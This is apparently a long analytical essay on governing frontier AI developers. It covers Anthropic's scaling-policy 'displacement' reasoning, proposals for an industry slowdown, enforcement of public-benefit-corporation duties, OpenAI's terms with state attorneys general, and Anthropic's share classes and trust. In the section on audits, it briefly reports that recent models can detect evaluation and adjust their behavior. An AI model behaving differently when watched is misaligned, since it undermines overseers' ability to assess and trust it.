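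*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In terms of the formula, Anthropic was claiming that displacement could exceed 100%. The claim may be right, but Anthropic also gained commercially from accepting it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

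People disagree about how much the original pledge promised. Anthropic had written that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that an earlier account of such commitments relied mainly on government policy and mentioned escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd for a promise to delay to mean "unless other groups are not also delaying". If a company can decide later whether its promise had that exception, the promise gives outsiders little protection.

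Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under the company's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

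This is a sensible place for a check, because almost any company can say that someone else would have done the same. But the trustees need a reliable estimate of displacement. Suppose the true figure for a model with 10 units of expected harm is 50%, but managers who want to launch put it at 90%. The trustees will think holding the model back would prevent 1 unit of harm, when it would prevent 5. They could then fail to do their job even if they approved the launch in good faith.

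### Slowing down together

Even if the displacement argument is right, it does not show that every company should go ahead. Suppose three companies are each about to release a model, and the three releases together would do 10 units of harm. If only one company holds back, its rivals take over most of its users, so the harm falls by just 2 units. A company loses 3 units by holding back, so none will do it alone. If all three held back, they would lose 9 units to prevent 10, which is worth doing if each can be sure that the others will hold back too.

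Anthropic has increasingly argued for an agreement of this kind. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if companies worldwide agreed to it and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). It also called for binding audits of the most advanced models that month, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

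On September 12 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His counterparts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined the call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The distinction is coherent, but it postpones the sacrifice that slowing down would require.

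To coordinate, companies would have to agree on what to limit, perhaps the computing power used in training or the abilities of a finished model. Someone would also have to check that they complied, because a secret violation could be worth billions. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell may also break antitrust law, so they might need a government's permission even for a voluntary arrangement.

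In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's public prospectus that the company would not pace development on its own. He thought it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would make the rest depend on the whole industry.

### The prospectus and the promise

On the first day of trading, Amodei made a promise that sounded much less conditional, to take "as long as is necessary". It covered training as well as deployment, and he added that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

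Anthropic had told prospective shareholders something different. According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, the company said in a draft of the prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. It also called safety "a collective responsibility". TechCentral.ie reported that in the public version, Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, and said that over 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter had come from models less than six months old.

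These documents do not contradict each other outright. A prospectus has to warn investors about what could reduce their returns, and a company can expect frequent launches while being willing to delay one. The sharper conflict is between Amodei's promise and the company's scaling policy. The policy lets Anthropic go ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, if the board and the trust agree. Amodei promised to wait until Anthropic was confident that its own systems were safe, with no exception for what rivals might do. If the trustees ever approve a report that relies on rivals' risks, outsiders should ask whether he kept that promise.

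Money alone would not force Anthropic to break the commitment. According to Mowshowitz, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised about $79 billion more in the listing. He quotes *The Wall Street Journal*, which put its cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, these would cost between $11 billion and $16 billion during a 90-day delay, the length Sharma suggests companies use as a stress test. Anthropic could afford several such delays even if it earned nothing in the meantime. It is less clear whether it would accept losing customers and its place at the frontier, which its founders consider essential to the mission.

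### What a company can still do alone

A company's example may persuade rivals to be more careful. To allow for this, the formula needs another term:

harm avoided = harm forgone × (1 − displacement) + harm that rivals avoid by following the example

If a company prevents 2 units of harm directly and its example leads others to prevent 3 more, its restraint prevents 5 in total. There is some evidence of such influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's scaling policy within a year of its first version. The news agency ANI reported that after Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. But these promises require less sacrifice than giving up a profitable model. Shapero reported that when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, the company acknowledged that the industry had not reached the consensus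 on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Rivals may also follow a company's example when it abandons a commitment.

A second reply is that law is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force forty months later, after ChatGPT had been released. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Fried and Reiter also think governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology, so they see some value in guardians inside companies.

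A guardian can act on a danger as soon as she learns about it. Strict liability gives regulation some of this flexibility, because legislators can make companies pay for harm without predicting what will go wrong. But courts act only after the harm has occurred, so a guardian may still be the only person who can prevent it.

For now, governance of the most advanced AI systems depends heavily on what companies voluntarily promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Rost calls those commitments the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, and the weakest design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgment, as Rost acknowledges, but few people would claim that existing law already makes guardians unnecessary.

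Regulation can also help guardians do their job better. Trustees who depend on managers for information would learn more from an auditor whom the managers could not dismiss. Strine recalls that Enron's board, made up mostly of respectable people, apparently did not know that the company was using its own shares to insure itself against a fall in their price. An auditor who examined every developer could also tell guardians how close rivals were to matching a model, without revealing trade secrets.

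Audits are particularly difficult in AI. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, and that full access to a model's internal workings and training records does not solve this problem. Anthropic admitted in its draft prospectus that this created "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, Wang and Soni reported. An auditor would therefore help most by checking facts about the company, such as whether managers shortened the tests or ignored the results.

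Strine thinks board governance matters even when there are outside rules. He recommends giving employees more room to raise concerns and creating a board committee for the risks specific to a company's industry, since audit committees are busy with finance. Few supporters of guardians would object to either. They disagree with him mainly if they expect good company structures to make strict laws unnecessary.

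### Bostrom's route through ordinary shares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Bostrom would let one or more companies develop it and encourage people around the world to buy their shares. Governments would set a framework for responsible development, the companies would have stronger corporate governance, and investors would have protection against the seizure of their property. He considers this imperfect but more practical than a state project modeled on the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI arrives soon.

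Wide ownership could change what shareholders want. In Hart and Zingales's takeover example, a plan earns $20 million in extra profit and does $50 million of harm to outsiders. If the people harmed owned the company, each in proportion to their share of the harm, they would lose $30 million overall and reject the plan out of self-interest alone. People who owned shares in every developer would also gain little when one took customers from another, so they would have less reason to want the developers to race.

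But people do not own shares in proportion to the harm they might suffer. If the victims owned 10% of the company, they would receive $2 million of the profit and bear all $50 million of the harm, while the other shareholders would make $18 million and hold 90% of the votes. Many people have no savings to invest, and someone who owns ten shares has no real influence on a launch. Wide ownership is more convincing as a way to share the gains from AI than as a way to prevent its harms, and Bostrom's plan still relies on governments to prevent them.

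### Measuring displacement

Both sides are largely guessing about displacement, and no one seems to have measured it for a withheld AI model. To do so, researchers would need to test rivals' models every month for the ability the company held back, and record when one matches it. Counting rival releases would not be enough, because a rival's model may have weaker abilities or better safeguards.

They would also need to know what people who wanted the withheld model did instead. If 100 criminal groups would have used it, and 80 did the same damage with a rival's model while 20 gave up, displacement was 80%. Police and security companies investigating attacks could often tell which tool the attackers had used, but they would rarely learn about the groups that gave up.

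Rivals' internal plans would help distinguish displacement from influence. A rival that moved a launch from March to January after a competitor held back was taking advantage of the opening, while one that postponed its launch to May for more testing may have been following the competitor's example. A launch that went ahead in March as planned could still undo the effect of the competitor's restraint, but it would not show that the restraint had led the rival to launch sooner. Regulators or outside evaluators with access to several companies could compare these plans with what happened.

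The same measurements should apply to regulation, because a national law can also shift harm elsewhere. Suppose one company's refusal prevents 2 of 10 units of harm, while a law that binds every company in the country prevents 4 because foreign developers cause the other 6. The law is twice as effective, but most of the harm still occurs. If a company's lead and example let it prevent 7 units by itself, supporters of guardians would have a good answer to Strine, at least for that kind of harm.

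## Whether anyone can enforce the mission in court

A purpose-driven company already has a mission in its legal documents, so a court could protect the public without new regulation by making the company keep to it. Whether this can work depends on whether directors have permission to pursue the mission or a duty to do so. Permission lets them give up profit for the mission without breaking the law, but only a duty requires them to pursue it. Even a duty may have little effect unless someone with the right to sue learns in time that directors are neglecting it and cares enough to go to court.

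### Why founders wanted permission

A dispute over craigslist, a classified ads website, shows what can happen to directors of an ordinary corporation who pursue a mission. The auction site eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004. The other two owners, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, were also craigslist's directors. They let people post most ads for free and did not want to earn much more from the site.

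After eBay launched a rival service, the two men adopted three defensive measures in January 2008 and told eBay only afterwards. They staggered the board's terms so that eBay could no longer elect a director by putting all its votes behind one candidate. They issued themselves new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%, just under the 25% that would have guaranteed it a seat under the old system. They adopted a poison pill to stop eBay from buying more shares. They argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay.

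In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected that argument, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly gives up on maximizing shareholders' wealth. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money. Such a company has to promote its value for its stockholders, and he wrote that the "'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that". He canceled the pill and the new shares but upheld the staggered board, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

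The decision leaves an ordinary board more freedom than the line about "Inc." suggests. The judge also found that the directors had adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and courts examine takeover defenses more closely than normal business decisions. He said the business judgment rule protects directors making normal decisions if they rationally judge that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

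In an ordinary corporation, a board can delay a dangerous model if it can plausibly argue that an accident would ruin the company's reputation. Its legal position is weaker if it admits that the delay will cost shareholders money to benefit the public. Public benefit corporation (PBC) law helps by letting directors say openly that they are delaying the model to protect the public.

### What Delaware requires of a PBC's directors

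The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* currently requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. But it gives none of these priority and provides no method for weighing them, so a board that gives a lot of weight to profit and a little to safety can still claim to have balanced the two.

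The duty is also very hard to breach. A director satisfies it if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose directors are deciding whether to launch a model that might help criminals design a pathogen. They read the safety team's findings, question the team for two hours and vote to launch. If a sensible person could have voted the same way, they have done their duty, even if most experts would have waited. They would be just as safe in court if they had voted to delay the launch by six months at a cost of $3 billion.

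Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. The director in the earlier example, who would give up $400,000 by turning down a plan that raises the share price, therefore still counts as disinterested. If she fails to balance properly, the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty under two rules that let companies shield directors from damages and cover their legal costs. She would rarely have to pay anything herself.

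Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the mission is supposed to help. Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the company for the injury but cannot sue its directors for neglecting the mission.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the standards, so it can choose easy ones. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

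Shareholders can also vote to end the company's PBC status, and with it the duty. Under the old rule, part of which appears in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers* (2019), this took two-thirds of the voting shares, as did becoming a PBC. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that Delaware abolished the two-thirds requirement in July 2020, along with the right of shareholders who opposed the change to have a court set a fair price for their shares. A simple majority can now approve either change, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

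Before 2020, shareholders who cared about the mission and held 40% of the votes could have blocked a company from giving up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), but now they cannot. The 2020 reform also made it easier for companies to become PBCs, and founders can still write a higher voting threshold into the charter. But PBC status alone is not a lasting commitment, and Musk's company xAI has already given it up.

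### Who can sue, and what they could win

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they need a minimum stake. At a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they file. At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks.

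In a private company worth $965 billion, a 2% stake is worth $19.3 billion if all shares have the same value. The rule is based on the number of shares rather than their value, so shareholders could meet it for less by holding a cheaper class. If the company listed at the same valuation, they would need only $2 million of stock.

Listing makes it much easier for shareholders to bring a suit, but it does not improve their chances of winning. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, the $2 million stake needed to sue is about one part in 875,000 of the company. Forty investors with $50,000 each could sue together. A single employee with the average holding of $44 million could sue alone if at least a twentieth of it was in shares she already owned.

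The lower threshold helps shareholders who think the company puts too much weight on its mission as well as those who think it puts too little. It doesn't help members of the public who own no stock. A charity worried about AI could buy $2 million of shares, but it would normally have to buy them before the board made the decision it wanted to challenge, because a shareholder who sues on a Delaware company's behalf must have owned stock at that time.

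Shareholders also have more to gain from some suits than from others. The two-month delay in the earlier example costs shareholders $400 million. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, someone with $2 million of stock would lose about $460, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A fund with a $10 billion stake would lose about $2.3 million and might think a lawsuit was worthwhile. The people whom the delay would spare $2 billion of harm have much more at stake than the fund, but they cannot sue to force the delay unless they own shares.

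If a shareholder did win, damages would do little for the mission. Directors would seldom owe any, and in a suit on the company's behalf, the money would go to the company. A court order would be more useful. A judge could stop a launch until the directors had read the safety evidence, or undo a decision made by directors with a conflict of interest. The judge would be much less likely to decide how many weeks of testing are enough.

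Any order would also have to come early. The craigslist case took more than two years from complaint to judgment, and the judge could still cancel the poison pill. But no judge can undo the release of a model once thousands of people have copied its files. Shareholders would need an emergency order to stop the release, and to get one they would have to learn about it beforehand.

### Other people who might go to court

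Shareholders are not the only possible enforcers, and for some purposes they are not the best ones.

| Possible enforcer | Right to sue | Information | Motive | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC shareholders | With 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed | A statement every two years, plus whatever they can get through a lawsuit | Mainly the share price | A halt to a decision or its reversal, but rarely damages |
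| State attorney general | Over a charity and its assets | Documents and meetings that the charity agrees to or the law requires | The public interest, reelection and local jobs | Compliance with agreed terms, or protection of the charity's assets |
| Donor or co-founder | Over their own gifts or promises to them, within a time limit | Good while they are insiders, poor afterwards | Principle, grievance or rivalry | Return of money to the charity, or new leaders |
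| Enforcer of a purpose trust | If the trust document or a court gives them one | Depends on the trust document | Depends on who they are | That trustees follow the trust's purpose |
| Investors misled about the mission | If they traded shares and lost money as a result | Public filings, plus internal documents during a lawsuit | Getting their money back | Damages to investors |

### The terms that OpenAI accepted

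State attorneys general have come closest to enforcing an AI company's mission. They oversee charities because the people a charity serves can rarely do so themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, a change that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, partly credited to pressure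 from her office and Bonta's. In October both officials agreed not to object to a revised plan, on several conditions.

The most important condition requires directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Because directors may not balance the two in these decisions, a director cannot defend a reckless launch by saying that she gave safety some weight.

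A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The nonprofit also keeps sole power to appoint the PBC's directors.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds ways to check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the PBC's mission or control. The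 attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

These terms are easier to enforce than a duty to benefit humanity, because a judge can readily tell whether OpenAI published a report or gave notice. But receiving notice doesn't give the attorney general the power to block a change. If he opposed one, he would have three weeks to persuade the nonprofit or find legal grounds to stop it. The nonprofit's control also lasts only as long as it holds its special shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

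Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts and advocates told CalMatters the for-profit company could end up in charge in numerous ways. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the dismissal of Altman in 2023, which looks very much like an attempt to impose them. But OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had enough leverage to defeat that attempt, and the new terms do little to reduce that leverage.

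The attorneys general also have aims of their own. The first numbered term in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. The introduction mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. A state that wants a company to stay may hesitate to take it to court. Pennsylvania's attorney general had a similar local motive when he blocked the sale of Hershey.

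Attorneys general can use these powers only when there is a charity to supervise. They had reason to examine OpenAI's whole restructuring because its parent was a nonprofit. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so they would have much less basis to intervene if the company weakened its mission.

### Why Musk lost

Musk's lawsuit might have shown whether a founding donor can enforce a mission. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he alleged that its leaders "stole a charity" by turning it into a profit-making business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to order more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and reverse the restructuring.

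On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk argued that he had understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

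The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that under the verdict form, they were to skip that question if they found the claims too late. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", which is roughly right. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the company "has been and will continue to be faithful" to its mission, but the verdict establishes neither that claim nor Musk's accusation.

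Musk said he would appeal, but other claims in the case, mainly about competition, were still undecided. He therefore asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to a Mondaq article written after August 10, she had not granted one and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. She had also sent the whole dispute to mediation, so a settlement could end it without a ruling on the mission.

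Time limits on lawsuits make gradual drift from the mission especially hard to challenge. If a company cut its testing in small steps over four years, a donor who sued after the first cut would seem alarmist. If she waited until the pattern was obvious, a three-year limit might prevent her from challenging the earliest cuts, although she could still challenge the later ones. Insiders have an additional difficulty, because the limit starts running when they learn the facts that would help them prove a breach.

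Donors may also have mixed motives. Musk founded xAI, a direct competitor, the year before he sued, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". But a rival can afford lawyers when an ordinary donor cannot, and a suit can serve the public even if the plaintiff wants to hurt a competitor. Musk's suit produced sworn testimony and hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and notes, which revealed more about how OpenAI's guardians worked than the company had ever published.

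### Trusts and misled investors

Anthropic's mission depends partly on its trustees, so someone might go to court to make them do their job. An ordinary private trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, serves an aim instead of particular people, so somebody else needs the power to enforce it.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it in court to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They are the most likely to complain if the trustees do too much, but managers and investors would often benefit if the trustees did too little. Nobody with the power to sue represents the public. Even a stockholder who cared about the mission would struggle to prove neglect, because the trustees have wide discretion. A founder worried about timid trustees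 could give the same power to an outside body with no stake in the company.

Securities law can enforce the mission indirectly, by punishing companies that mislead investors about it. Suppose a listed company tells investors that it tests every model for eight weeks but actually tests for two. After an accident reveals the truth, its shares fall from $100 to $80. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $100 because of the false claim might recover up to $20,000. People hurt in the accident would get nothing from her suit. If the company cut its testing short and nothing went wrong, investors would probably never find out and would have no loss to recover.

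A recent case about Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how large such claims can become. In March 2026 a jury found that he had misled Twitter's shareholders with two posts in May 2022, though the judge later set aside the finding on one of them. The shareholders' lawyer estimated the potential cost at $2.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). Musk argues in his appeal that the shareholders did not show that his statements caused their losses.

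That case concerned a claim about a particular deal. Investors would find it harder to win a suit over a promise to benefit humanity, because courts often treat such language as too vague to rely on. The risk of liability may also lead companies to promise less. A company that tells investors it will always put safety first risks a lawsuit, while one that warns them that safety and profit may conflict, as Anthropic did, is better protected whichever it chooses.

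### Whether weak enforcement is a flaw

One view is that the mission is optional. A PBC's board can pursue the public benefit vigorously or hardly at all, and nobody can make it change course as long as it follows a careful process. Shareholders can remove directors who do too much for the public, unless the company has given that power to someone else, but the public has no power to remove directors who neglect it. On this view, the duty to pursue the public benefit differs little from the permission to do so that directors wanted after *eBay v. Newmark*.

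The other view is that directors need this freedom to pursue a mission at all. The law protects a cautious board from shareholders who want more profit, as well as a careless board from people who want more safety. If anyone with an interest in the public benefit could sue, patients could take a board to court for delaying a model that might help discover drugs, and a group worried about pathogens could sue if the board released it. Both sides would have a reasonable case, and a judge would have to settle a question on which experts disagree. Directors might then choose whatever was easiest to defend in court instead of what they thought was best.

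The second view is more convincing on hard judgments about risk. Courts are poorly suited to deciding whether a model needs four more weeks of testing, and weak enforcement on that question is probably better than strong enforcement. But they can decide whether directors saw the test results, whether managers hid an accident, or whether the company published a promised report. Enforcing these narrower duties would leave directors free to make the hard judgments about risk.

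Delaware's statute allows founders to add some of this protection. They can use the charter to require the company to publish its public benefit statement every year and have an outsider check it. They can also provide that a serious failure to balance competing interests counts as bad faith, which would make it harder for directors to avoid paying damages. These provisions would expose directors to more lawsuits, including some from investors who thought the directors cared too much about safety. Founders who left them out might be trying to protect their directors' judgment or to keep the mission optional, and a reader could not tell which from the charter alone.

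## Who can override whom, and on which decisions

Courts will seldom make directors pursue a mission, so whether a company pursues its mission depends largely on who holds power inside it. An outsider can work this out by checking the charter and related agreements for who appoints and removes each director, who fills vacancies, who can change the charter, which decisions need someone's consent, and when each power ends.

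The next step is to find the fewest people who could together override the guardians on a decision. The answer usually depends on the decision. Suppose guardians elect three of a company's five directors and investors elect the other two. The guardians' powers last ten years unless shareholders with two-thirds of the votes abolish them sooner. Three funds hold 30%, 25% and 15% of the votes, and one supplier provides all the computing power.

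| Way to defeat the guardians | Smallest group that can do it |
|---|---|
| Outvote their directors on a launch | The two investor directors and one director whom the guardians elected |
| Abolish their powers | The three funds, with 70% of the votes |
| Wait for their powers to end | Nobody has to act |
| Threaten to cut off the company | The supplier |

The guardians formally have a majority, but they lose it if one of their directors wavers. Agreement matters as well as numbers, so three funds that all want a quick launch are more dangerous to the guardians than two founders who rarely agree. The supplier's power belongs in the table, even though it will not appear in any charter, because OpenAI's staff and Microsoft defeated the company's directors in 2023 when nobody had the votes to overrule them.

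### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus divides its common stock into five classes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these classes and the rules for the founders' share. The details of the employees' shares come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in thezvi.

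| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profit | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other insiders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | No end date |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | None | No end date |
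| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | When Class F ends |

Class N keeps two of Anthropic's largest suppliers out of shareholder votes, though they keep their leverage as suppliers. Class F gives the founders control of those votes however many new shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If there is no majority, for example because one founder has left and the other six are evenly divided, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60% of Class A votes then favored a merger, 60% of Class F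 votes would also count in favor, and the public would in effect have decided.

The trust has no vote on general matters. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus also gives it no authority over strategy or daily management. Its power therefore depends on how many directors it can choose without anyone else's agreement.

### Electing a majority and removing one

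The prospectus says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board, and Reuters counted four of the seven seats as the trust's. According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, however, the trust elects only three directors outright. The holders of the founders' share and the Class A shares elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the committee.

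Suppose the trustees decide that the chief executive has misled them about a dangerous model and must be removed. They can replace their own three directors within days if those directors will not act, but they still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sides with the chief executive, the motion fails by four votes to three, and the trustees cannot replace that director without the nominating committee's consent. A majority of that committee can therefore defeat the trust, even though the trust nominated four of the seven directors. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law scholar, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

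The founders also need the seventh director. They can reject candidates but cannot nominate their own, so the seat should go to someone both sides can accept. That person may well be sensible, but a trustee who expects a fight over safety will find it hard to get an ally appointed. If the two sides cannot agree, the seat stays empty and the board may split three to three. Managers keep running the company in the meantime, so a deadlock benefits anyone who favors what the managers are already doing.

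Before Anthropic listed, its board was evenly split between the trust's appointees and other directors. When Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, became a director in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month, and the trust had still not filled his seat by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors on each side, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trust had probably been entitled to elect a majority since late 2024, but its appointees held one for only a few weeks and lost it without anyone overriding the trustees, who had left Kreps's seat empty.

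The trustees can also block each other. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its prospectus. If the trust decides by simple majority, two of the four could stop it from replacing anyone.

Advance notice doesn't let the trust block a decision if its directors lack the votes. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to tell the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumes this was meant to let the trust's directors stop a step the trust disliked. But three directors out of seven can only object to the transfer, not stop it.

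### Whether founders and employees can end the trust

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He added that employees receive their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This is a clever way to allocate votes, because people who have given away much of their stock gain less from a reckless launch. But they still work for the managers whom the trust is supposed to check, and they may have more confidence in the founders than in four outsiders.

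Other accounts make it likely that he is right but leave the mechanism unclear. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. The power to end the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

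How easily the founders could use that power depends on the majority required and on whether their special share counts toward it. Financial Express reports that each founder will hold about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, so together they will hold about 22%. With the special share, they will have about 61% of all general votes. The table shows how much support they would need from the other Class A shareholders, including employees, assuming that Class A and perhaps Class F can vote on ending the trust.

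| Majority needed to end the trust | Founders in favor, special share counts | Founders in favor, special share does not count | Founders against, special share does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 14% of the others | 57% | 86% |
| 75% | 35% | 68% | 97% |
| 85% | 61% | 81% | Impossible |

The listing changed who benefits from the kill switch, whether or not the founders' special share counts. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's and named the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference. If the special share counts, investors can no longer use that power without the founders, because nobody else can reach any of the required majorities when the founders are opposed. If it does not count, investors would still need almost everyone else. The founders would need far fewer allies than any outside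 investor.

### What happens as the founders leave

A founder can lose a place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. As founders leave, the number needed to control the special share falls from four of seven to three of five, then two of three. Just before the share lapses, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Under the draft, founders' successors also count toward the minimum needed to keep the share in force, so it may outlast most of the original seven.

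Once it lapses, ordinary shareholders fill the three board seats that the founders had effectively filled. The employees' special votes end at the same time, but the trust's share continues. KSL reports that the board will also become staggered, so shareholders will have to win more than one annual vote to replace the directors they elect.

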